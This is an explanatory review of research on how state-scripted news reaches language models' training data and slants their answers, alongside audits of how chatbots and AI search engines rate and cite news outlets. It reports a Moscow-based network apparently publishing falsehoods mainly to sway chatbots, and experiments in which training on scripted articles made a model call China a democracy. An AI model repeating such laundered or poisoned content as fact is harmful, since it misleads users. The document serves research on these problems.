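China's government scripts some of the news in the country's papers, so researchers can trace consistent official text into a real training corpus. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced such text from the web to the answers of commercial chatbots in six linked studies. They use "state-coordinated media" to mean news that the government has scripted or selected, whichever outlet prints it.

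The researchers compared two collections of articles with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus of web pages. The first collection contained 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central authorities. The second contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

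Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to score at least 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked a sample. Among pairs that scored just above the threshold, one assistant judged that 86% showed copying from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did. Most matches were pages that shared some passages with a state-coordinated article rather than reprinting it in full.

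About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese corpus. The rate was about the same for pages about football and the weather, but it ranged from 3.3% to 24.0% for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, depending on the keyword.

Waight and colleagues report that the matched documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's own web address by about 41 to 1. This comparison understates the amount of Wikipedia text in the corpus, because it counts state text anywhere on the web but Wikipedia's text only at its original address. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was still about 12 to 1.

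### Text that has lost its source

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from websites the researchers identified as belonging to the Chinese government or a Chinese news organisation, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The researchers' list of these sites was incomplete, so 12.2% is probably too low. The ten sites with the most matches included the State Council's website and several official news sites, but also a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The researchers think much of the overlap comes from standard official wording that has spread across the Chinese internet, often without anyone reprinting a particular article.

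This limits what source priors can do. If a ministry's sentence appears on a machine manufacturer's website, a model's opinion of the ministry won't affect how it treats the sentence. Even if a developer gave the model every web address during training, and the model learned to distrust every government and news site on the researchers' list, it would still give full weight to about seven-eighths of the matched documents, based on the researchers' figures.

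The outlet's name can mislead even when the text includes it, because both commercial and party newspapers printed the scripted articles. A model that trusted a commercial paper for its independent reporting would also trust the scripted articles it printed. Waight and colleagues call the result laundering, because the text keeps the government's message but no longer shows that the government wrote it.

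A model may also be unable to correct for this later, because the models in the experiments with labelled definitions seemed to discount a bad source during training and not when they answered.

The model could perhaps learn to recognise the official wording, which is distinctive enough for a simple statistical method to pick out. But it would also need training text in which better evidence contradicts that wording, and censorship removes many of the Chinese pages that would do so.

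### From the corpus to the answers

CulturaX is an open corpus, and companies don't publish what their models train on. To check whether commercial models had seen this material, Waight and colleagues chose the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted the phrase as memorised if they could turn the model's ending into the real one by changing less than about 40% of the characters.

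The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. That was at least as high as the rate for 1,000 phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models had trained on such wording, but it doesn't show which websites the wording came from or whether it affected their other answers.

To test the effect on answers, the researchers further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open model whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained each version on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages that matched neither collection. They then used the same English examples to train every version to answer questions. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answers to 144 prompts about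 China were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

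The 80% is weak evidence of how much the same text would affect a commercial model. Text has more effect when a model trains on it last, and Llama 2 saw the scripted articles after almost everything else. It had also seen little other Chinese text that could offset them. The difference between the three kinds of document is more informative, because it suggests that scripting has an effect beyond that of Chinese text or state-controlled news in general. The effect was strongest when the researchers asked questions in Chinese, but it also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

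The researchers couldn't change the training data of commercial models, so they tested a prediction about the models' answers. If state-coordinated text affects a model's answers mainly in the language of the text, its answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated each pair of answers into a common language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language each was originally in. On questions about China, they chose the answer originally given in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On other questions, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

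When language models were the judges, the figure for China was 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several of the models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. A repeat of the test gave the same result, using about 950 questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

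The last study looked beyond China to 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. A country's own media therefore probably supply much of the text in that language about its politics. The researchers asked each model about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, according to the World Press Freedom Index, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its leaders and institutions. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were somewhat more critical.

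### The rerun on newer models

The paper spent about a year and a half in review at *Nature*, and most of the models in it were out of date when it was published in 2026. The researchers therefore repeated three of the studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports that the less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers were in the local language compared with English (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

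The newer models also completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases from memory, as one would expect of larger models. They completed more of the ordinary phrases too. Some of the rise may come from a change in method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the researchers told the newer models to continue the text directly without commenting on it, but reused the older models' earlier answers, collected without that instruction.

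Comparing a model's answers between languages can miss a slant that appears in both. The project's *Model Audit* found a small gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with the Chinese answer more favourable 59% of the time, because the model's English answers already praised China's political system. When the researchers compared models within each language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both. A company could also remove the gap without changing what its model trained on, for instance by translating every question into English behind the scenes.

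### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is conclusive and that each has other possible explanations, some more benign. People writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China than those writing in English, without any official involvement. The Llama experiment gives this some support, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable. Part of the gap between Chinese and English would therefore probably exist without scripted news, although censorship affects ordinary web pages too.

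English isn't a neutral standard either. The studies measured which answer was more favourable, not whether either was accurate, so a gap could partly reflect English text that is too harsh. The researchers mention evidence that competition between news outlets creates a demand for negative news, which might explain why answers in some free countries' languages were more critical than the English ones. Using Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language gave mostly the same pattern, so English coverage can't be the whole explanation.

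The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. Countries without a free press differ from Norway in many other ways, and some of their languages have so little text online that a few official websites could make up a large part of it. The researchers expect official influence to be strongest in these languages. They also found signs of the same process in a small study of national vaccination schedules, where the institutions were health authorities rather than propaganda departments. Text that institutions repeat in standard wording can reach a model whether it is true or false.

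The case for state influence depends on all six studies together, and state influence does seem to be the best single explanation of them. The presence of state-coordinated text in training data and the difference between languages are both well established. It is still unknown how much of that difference comes from scripts, censorship or ordinary national feeling, because nobody has trained a large commercial model with and without the state-coordinated text.

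State-coordinated news can influence chatbots even when no government intends it to. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but expects them to try. NewsGuard, however, concluded that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was already publishing falsehoods mainly to influence chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network had published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

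### Chatbots against search engines

In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated false Russian narratives in 31.75% of 570 responses, including 29 responses that added a warning. A more recent test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR had a more reassuring result, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

The test used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one worded as if the story were true. For example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, so the second question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered them into Google, Bing,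 DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and also collected the AI summaries that the first three show above their results.

An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately in the body, and reached the right conclusion. On average the chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time, and all six corrected the story about the monastery.

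NPR compared the chatbots with search engines on their worst failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass. Even so, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries failed more often than the search engines, although Google's debunked most of the stories. Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

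NewsGuard chose the stories for the test, supplied the fact-checks that served as the answer key, helped write the questions and ran the chatbot queries, while NPR judged the answers. NewsGuard's business includes tracking falsehoods, so if anything it had an interest in finding more failures. The choice of stories probably matters more, because professional fact-checkers had already investigated every one, which makes it likely that a chatbot searching the web could find a correction. The test also covered only 15 stories. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the answers marked as failures still gave useful context.

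### Why both findings can be true

NPR asked about specific recent events that either happened or didn't, while Waight and colleagues mostly asked about leaders, institutions and political systems and measured whose side the answers favoured. A chatbot can correctly deny that Ukraine bombed the monastery and still describe China's legislature more warmly in Chinese than in English, a difference in tone that can't be fact-checked.

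The language also differed, because NPR and NewsGuard asked all their questions in English, where Waight and colleagues would expect Chinese state media to have the least influence. When asked in English about the number of signatures on a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not audited data. When NewsGuard asked about the same petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek repeated the false figure and cited the Chinese site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Copilot cited an English-language site from a network of fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. These are different chatbots, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, but it suggests that NPR's results might have been worse in Mandarin.

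ChatGPT's answer about the petition also shows that a model can apply its source priors when it can see the source. The chatbots in NPR's test could search the web, and search results include addresses and outlets' names, which pretraining text usually lacks. A model may therefore be good at noticing that a claim in its search results comes from Chinese state media, and still describe the Chinese government in ways influenced by unlabelled state text from years earlier in its pretraining data.

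Visible sources help only if they are genuine and the model takes them into account. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it. Pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated *Le Point*, and trust in the magazine made the false claim more believable. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded.

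A chatbot can cite a state outlet without endorsing its claims. A report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of chatbot responses about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). That figure counts responses in which such material appeared, presumably including those that cited a state outlet to correct it. It therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a worse problem than NPR's finding that chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them.

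The supply of reliable pages affects both training and search. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) argues in a memo that chatbots often send readers to state media because those sites are free, while many large Western news organisations charge for access and block AI companies' crawlers. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich who has run similar audits, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers have found that a model's answers on these subjects can improve greatly once fact-checking articles enter its training data.

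## Model ratings of news outlets compared with professional ratings

Several audits compare models' stated ratings of news outlets with those of professional raters. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) did this with 7,523 news sites. Its final version tested nine 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Each model received only a site's web address, such as reuters.com, and instructions to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1, explain the rating briefly, and answer −1 if it didn't know the site. All nine models rated Reuters above 0.9. GPT-4o rated it 1.0, with the explanation that Reuters is known for accurate and unbiased reporting.

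The researchers compared the ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 when two raters put the sites in exactly the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a site's two ranks and n is the number of sites. Only the order counts, so a model loses nothing by being stricter than the experts across the board.

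On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the correlations between each model's ratings and the experts' ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 and averaged 0.50. The models came from three competing companies but agreed much more with each other than with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.79. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise what is written about each outlet in their training text, and that the companies probably train on much of the same text.

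Those 3,077 sites were 41% of the total. The models answered −1 more often for less popular sites. Each company's larger models also gave this answer more often than its smaller ones, which made more mistakes instead. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found two common errors. The first was confusing one organisation with another. For example, five of the nine models took aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. The second was rating a site that the model had failed to identify.

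Larger models were only slightly better at ranking the sites they did rate. GPT-3.5, an older model, reached 0.50, the same as the average of the nine newer ones. Perhaps it had already learned most of what people have written online about outlets' reputations. The expert ratings also contain noise, so even a perfect judge of reliability wouldn't score 1.

### How Media Bias/Fact Check scores an outlet

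Many audits treat ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) as the correct answers because its reports are public and cover thousands of sites. MBFC rates factual reporting from "very low" to "very high".

To rate an outlet's political bias, MBFC looks at its editorial positions in 16 policy areas, which Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) list in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*. The areas include abortion, taxes, gun rights, immigration and voter ID, and each has a defined left-wing and right-wing position. The labels run from extreme left to extreme right, with "least biased" in the middle.

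MBFC also rates an outlet's overall credibility as high, medium or low. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this rating combines factual accuracy, bias, and traffic and longevity. An accurate outlet can therefore be rated lower for being far from the political centre, and presumably higher for being old and popular. A model that matches these ratings is partly matching MBFC's view of politics and popularity.

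The 16 policy areas also reflect American politics and may not suit outlets in other countries. *LLMs Left, right, and center* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) notes that MBFC has rated more right-wing sites than left-wing ones, because users usually request ratings of right-leaning sites.

### How far professional raters agree

Yang and Menczer's expert ratings came from Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), who compared six sets of ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. Rank correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The table shows some of the ratings, collected in 2022, with each set rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

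| Site | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Eight fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The raters agree closely on Fox News but very little on Common Dreams, a progressive site. Their scales also differ. A common cut-off for an unreliable site is 0.60. Of the sites the fact-checkers rated, 80% fall below it, compared with 29% of those Ad Fontes rated. This is partly because they rated different sites.

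Lin and colleagues conclude that experts generally agree on the relative quality of news sites. That seems right for the clear cases, but the six sets of ratings aren't all independent. One, the Iffy index, lists sites that MBFC rated as having low credibility. Another combines lists from several media and fact-checking organisations.

The researchers pooled the sets of ratings into a single score for each of 11,520 sites. Most raters had covered only a fraction of the sites, so a program estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones. It produced several versions, and the researchers kept the one in which ratings from different raters correlated most strongly. The score is a sensible way to cover many sites, but an obscure site's score may depend heavily on estimated ratings.

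A correlation of 0.50 with the pooled score probably means that the models agree with the experts' shared view somewhat less than a typical expert does. Hernandes and Corsi point out that an early version of Yang and Menczer's result, 0.54, was in the middle of the range of agreement between professional raters. That comparison is a little generous to the models, because every set of professional ratings correlated at least 0.67 with the pooled score, excluding the Iffy index, which only marks sites as unreliable or not. However, the 0.67 is a different kind of correlation, and each set helped create the pooled score, which pushes the figure up.

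Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* has since pooled ratings in a similar way for 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries. The wider coverage would help to test models on outlets outside the United States, though pooling can't remove a bias that all the raters share.

### Reliable outlets that models reject

Yang and Menczer's correlations don't show which kinds of outlet the models get wrong. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, label outlets as either reliable or unreliable. They gave the models the text of each outlet's homepage but no definition of reliability.

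The researchers started with 7,715 English-language outlets and ended up with 2,286, mainly because many sites were inactive or blocked automated downloads. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of these as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable. The models agreed with 85% to 97% of the "unreliable" ratings, but they were worse at recognising reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini rated 32% of the reliable outlets as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

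One possible reason is that a homepage doesn't show everything NewsGuard considers, such as whether an outlet corrects its errors. Even a homepage with no visible problems may therefore give a model too little evidence to rate the outlet favorably.

Comparing the models with MBFC on 916 of the outlets gave similar results. The models often matched more than 90% of its high and low credibility ratings. But GPT-4o mini labeled 75% of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash divided them more evenly. The models had only two labels to choose from, so neither is clearly wrong for an outlet in the middle. But a search tool that dropped every "unreliable" source would keep very different outlets depending on which model it used.

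### Political leaning and partisan identities

The models' errors also varied with outlets' political orientation. NewsGuard's reliability criteria are apolitical, but its data include a rough political label for each outlet, which Loru and colleagues used to sort the errors. Every model classified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than it did reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers think this comes from the training text rather than from partisanship. In their view, extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together there, so a model may confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use some of the same words.

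Yang and Menczer found a similar lean using a different set of expert ratings. They used 2,683 sites for which earlier research had measured whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter, and subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's. Seven of the nine models overrated left-leaning sites relative to right-leaning ones. However, the experts also rated the left-leaning sites higher on average, so a model that only spread its scores more widely than the experts did could look biased.

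They then added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. Every model favoured right-leaning sites as a Republican, and every model except o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites as a Democrat. Five models showed no significant bias as an Independent, while the other four still leaned left, but less than as Democrats.

When the models were not assigned an identity, their ratings were closest to those they gave as Independents and furthest from those they gave as Republicans. The ratings they gave as Independents matched the experts' ratings better than their default ratings did, and the average across all three identities matched about as well. A developer could therefore reduce the models' political lean by adding one sentence that tells them to answer as an Independent. However, users who tell a chatbot their politics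 might get ratings that favor their own side.

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared the ratings of Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-oss 120B with those of the public as well as experts. It covered 27 American and 20 German outlets. The table gives the rank correlations for the credibility of the American outlets.

| Compared with | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-oss 120B |
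|---|---|---|---|
| MBFC | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Democrats | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Independents | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Republicans | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

MBFC's own ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with Democrats' ratings and a negative but not statistically significant correlation with Republicans'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may appear to lean left because they follow the experts, whose views are closer to the left's.

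This could explain why the models agree more with Democrats than with Republicans, but not the results of the other two studies, because those studies measured how far the models departed from expert ratings. If a model had copied NewsGuard perfectly, Loru and colleagues would have found no errors to sort by politics. Some of the lean therefore seems to come from the models, in addition to any lean the experts have.

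The correlations with MBFC are also far higher than Yang and Menczer's 0.50, and higher still for the German outlets (0.86 to 0.93). This may be partly because the models are mostly newer, but the choice of outlets probably matters more. Yang and Menczer's thousands of sites included many obscure ones, while Wenzel Neves and colleagues used outlets well known enough to appear in opinion surveys. They also compared the models with a single rater's public labels, which the models may have read.

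### The form of a judgment

Loru and colleagues focused more on how the models reached their ratings than on how often they were right. They had the models list words that justified each rating and words from the homepage that had decided it. The models justified their ratings of reliable outlets with words about neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, and those of unreliable outlets with words such as "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias". The words from unreliable outlets' homepages were often political, such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state". The phrase "local news" counted in an outlet's favour.

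The models also listed words to summarise each homepage, and these were much the same for reliable and unreliable outlets. Since the two groups covered similar topics, the models' ratings seemed to depend more on presentation than on topic. But the words a model lists as reasons are only indirect evidence of what caused its rating, because it can list "transparency" without having looked for the owner's name.

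In a simpler test, the researchers removed the homepage and gave two of the models only the web address. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses members of a category or puts too many outlets into it. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Reading the page made almost no difference for GPT-4o mini, so much of its rating probably came from what the model already associated with the outlet's name.

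Loru and colleagues argue that such ratings only look like judgments. A professional calls an outlet reliable after checking things like its ownership and its corrections, while a model produces the word because of patterns in text. The researchers call the result "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 volunteers followed the same procedure to judge news outlets. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups assessed, Gemini identified every unreliable outlet but also judged many reliable ones unreliable. The volunteers' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's.

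Gemini and the volunteers both usually put factual accuracy first. Gemini also ranked ownership transparency highly, while the volunteers often put it last and gave more weight to style and manipulative language. The experiment doesn't really support the researchers' claim that the volunteers' emphasis on accuracy probably reflects reasoning about the content, while Gemini's reflects learned patterns. The volunteers came no closer to NewsGuard's verdicts, and Gemini's emphasis on ownership is closer to what professional raters look at. Neither group could verify much from a homepage and two articles.

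One could reply to Loru and colleagues that a correct rating is useful however the model reached it. Most people who trust Reuters know its reputation but have never read its corrections policy, and someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar newspaper usually just wants to know its reputation. Yang and Menczer suggest that models could provide a cheap and accessible reference, and Loru and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't make the ratings useless.

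A model's rating works well for an established outlet that deserves its reputation, but less well for one that is new, has changed owners or has faked its reputation. Yang and Menczer warn that someone could create fake review sites to get false praise for an outlet into models' training data. Asking a second model might not reveal the error, since models that learned from the same text are likely to make the same one.

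### Did the models read the raters' scores?

If a model learned MBFC's rating of an outlet in training, its agreement with MBFC comes partly from repeating that rating. Wenzel Neves and colleagues looked for signs of this in the reasons their models generated. AllSides or MBFC appeared in 1.8% of GPT-oss's reasons, 0.04% of Llama's and none of Mixtral's.

The researchers conclude that two of the three models were trained on the ratings. That is plausible, but a model can mention MBFC without having memorized its rating of a particular outlet, or memorize the rating without mentioning its source. Mixtral never named a rater, yet its ratings had the highest correlation with MBFC's on the American outlets, so mentions of a rater aren't enough to show which models were trained on the ratings.

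Some evidence suggests that models don't copy professional ratings wholesale. A model that had memorised all of MBFC's ratings should have scored above 0.50 in Yang and Menczer's audit, because those ratings had a correlation of at least 0.67 with the pooled score. Models also agreed with many of NewsGuard's ratings, even though they are less likely to have been trained on its full database, which is proprietary. However, news coverage does include NewsGuard's scores for individual well-known outlets.

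Mujahid and colleagues found that older models were much less accurate at predicting MBFC's factuality labels than its political ones. Given only an outlet's name, Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three factuality labels 56.5% of the time, slightly below the 57.1% it would have scored by always answering "high". It identified 79% of the low-factuality outlets, so it wasn't merely guessing, but it also rated many good outlets too low. It was right about political leaning 87.4% of the time.

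Hernandes and Corsi's study shows the same pattern. GPT-4's ratings of political leaning had a rank correlation of 0.89 with MBFC's. GPT-4 declined to classify about two-thirds of the 5,877 sites, and it was more likely to decline obscure sites and those MBFC placed in the centre. Models may have had more chances to learn about outlets' leaning than their accuracy, because writers mention leaning more often.

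GPT-4 didn't always agree with the raters, even on famous outlets. It rated *The Economist* centre-right, while MBFC rates it centre and both AllSides and Ad Fontes rate it as leaning slightly left. When asked why, GPT-4 cited the magazine's support for free markets. That argument is reasonable, but it could also have come from GPT-4's training data.

A better test would use outlets that no rater had assessed when the model was trained. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, included 30 such outlets among 300 that MBFC had rated by the time of the study. They also included 30 familiar outlets represented only by articles published after the models' release. Llama 3.3 couldn't correctly identify any of these 60 outlets from their articles when the outlets' names were withheld.

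The first method tested, adapted from Mujahid and colleagues, asks a model questions about an outlet and trains a simple classifier on the answers. It predicted MBFC's factuality label correctly for 84.9% of the outlets, but most of its errors were on the 30 new ones. Such errors would be expected if the method relies on the model remembering an outlet's reputation, because a new outlet doesn't have one yet.

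The researchers' own method hid the outlets' names and had Llama 3.3 check each article against Google search results. It then gave more weight to recent articles, using

weight = 1 ÷ (year of newest article − year of this article + 1)

so an article two years older than the newest counts for a third as much. Across all 300 outlets, this raised accuracy from 90% to 95%. It suggests that a model can help with something closer to a professional rater's checks when a developer builds the checks into the process. It isn't fully independent of MBFC, because a small decision tree learned from MBFC's labels how to turn the article verdicts into a rating. The search results could also include pages that discuss the outlet's reputation.

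Researchers could also look at outlets that one rater scores very differently from the others. In 2022, MBFC scored Before It's News at 0.42, while three other raters put it at or near zero. A model that repeatedly reproduced MBFC's unusual scores would probably have learned them from MBFC. If MBFC changed an outlet's rating after a model's training ended and the model still gave the old one, that would suggest that it had memorized the rating, but wouldn't prove it, since the outlet itself might have changed. None of these audits tried either test.

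### What AI search engines cite

A model's stated rating doesn't determine which sites an AI search engine shows its users. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to ordinary Google and Bing and to six AI services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot. Most queries came from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025, or from related questions that Google suggested.

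The AI services cited an average of 4.3 pages per response, while the ordinary search engines listed 10.3. Grok cited no pages in 82% of its responses, and Gemini cited none in 38%. Of all the sites in the study, 37% appeared only in the AI services' citations. When an AI service and an ordinary search engine returned the same site for a query, that site was most often the search engine's first result.

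Some of the choices fit the models' stated ratings. ChatGPT cited Reuters and the Associated Press more often than Google or Bing listed them, while the two search engines favoured CNN, USA Today and the opinion site Townhall.

Zhang and colleagues also used MBFC's ratings to score the credibility of the cited sites from −10 to 10. Most of the AI services scored between Google and Bing, and Gemini scored lowest of all. But this result depends heavily on Wikipedia, which scored only −0.9. Wikipedia accounted for 32% of all appearances by rated sites and 41% of Gemini's citations. A reader who considers Wikipedia a good source would judge Gemini very differently.

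Bing had the highest credibility score, but 28% of its listed sites were pages on bing.com and another 9% were on cambridge.org, both of which have high ratings. An engine can apparently score well by relying on a few sites that MBFC rates highly. This casts doubt on the researchers' inference from Gemini's low score that citing more varied sources improves credibility.

All the services, including ordinary Google and Bing, leaned left on MBFC's political scale. Gemini stood out because 6.4% of the sites it cited were far to the left. Since the ordinary search engines leaned the same way, some of the lean probably comes from the queries and from what is available on the web.

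The researchers also trained a program to predict whether a site appeared only in AI citations or only in ordinary search results. Its inputs included MBFC's factuality and bias scores, but these weren't among the six most useful. The site's popularity and its number of outgoing links mattered most, and the AI services tended to cite less popular sites. This doesn't show that the models ignored reliability, because MBFC hadn't rated many of the sites and the program used the average score for those.

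These citations are also hard to compare with the models' stated ratings because Zhang and colleagues could see only the pages that each service cited, not the other pages that the search software had given the model. If Gemini cites Wikipedia, it may have chosen Wikipedia over a good newspaper, or the newspaper may not have been among the results.

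## The same article under a different outlet's name

An AI search engine that cites Reuters more often than Townhall may favour Reuters's name, or Reuters may have had better articles. To tell these apart, researchers keep the article the same and change the outlet's name. Schuster and colleagues trace research on how a source's identity affects people's judgments to 1951. Similar experiments work on language models.

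### Sixty outlets and one story

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues) tested 12 models from six developers. Ten were small open models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano.

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o write 25 pairs of short news stories. Both stories in a pair reported the same event, such as a Macklemore concert in Chicago that rain cut short, but in different words. The researchers put an outlet's name above each story and told the model to act as an experienced news editor and choose the one it would rather publish, based on journalistic standards. They compared 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, the centre and the right, and controlled for the order of the stories.

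An outlet's score is the share of its comparisons that it won. If only the text mattered, every outlet would win about half. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores in percentage points. If a model always followed one strict ranking of all 60 outlets, the standard deviation would be about 29.

| Model | Comparing two outlets' names | Choosing between two stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
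| GPT-4.1 Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.7 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.7 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 21.3 | 4.1 |

When the researchers showed most of these models only two names and asked which outlet had better standards, the models' choices came close to a strict ranking. The names mattered less when the models also had stories to read, but still mattered a lot. With a standard deviation of 18, an outlet one standard deviation above the average wins about 68% of its comparisons, although its stories are no better than other outlets'. The models with strong preferences also largely agreed on which outlets to prefer.

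Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. That is true of the Qwen and Llama models in the table, but GPT-4.1 Nano had slightly stronger preferences than the larger GPT-4.1 Mini, and Ministral 8B had stronger preferences than Mistral Nemo 12B. Size seems to matter mainly among the smallest models, which may not have learned enough about the outlets to have a preference.

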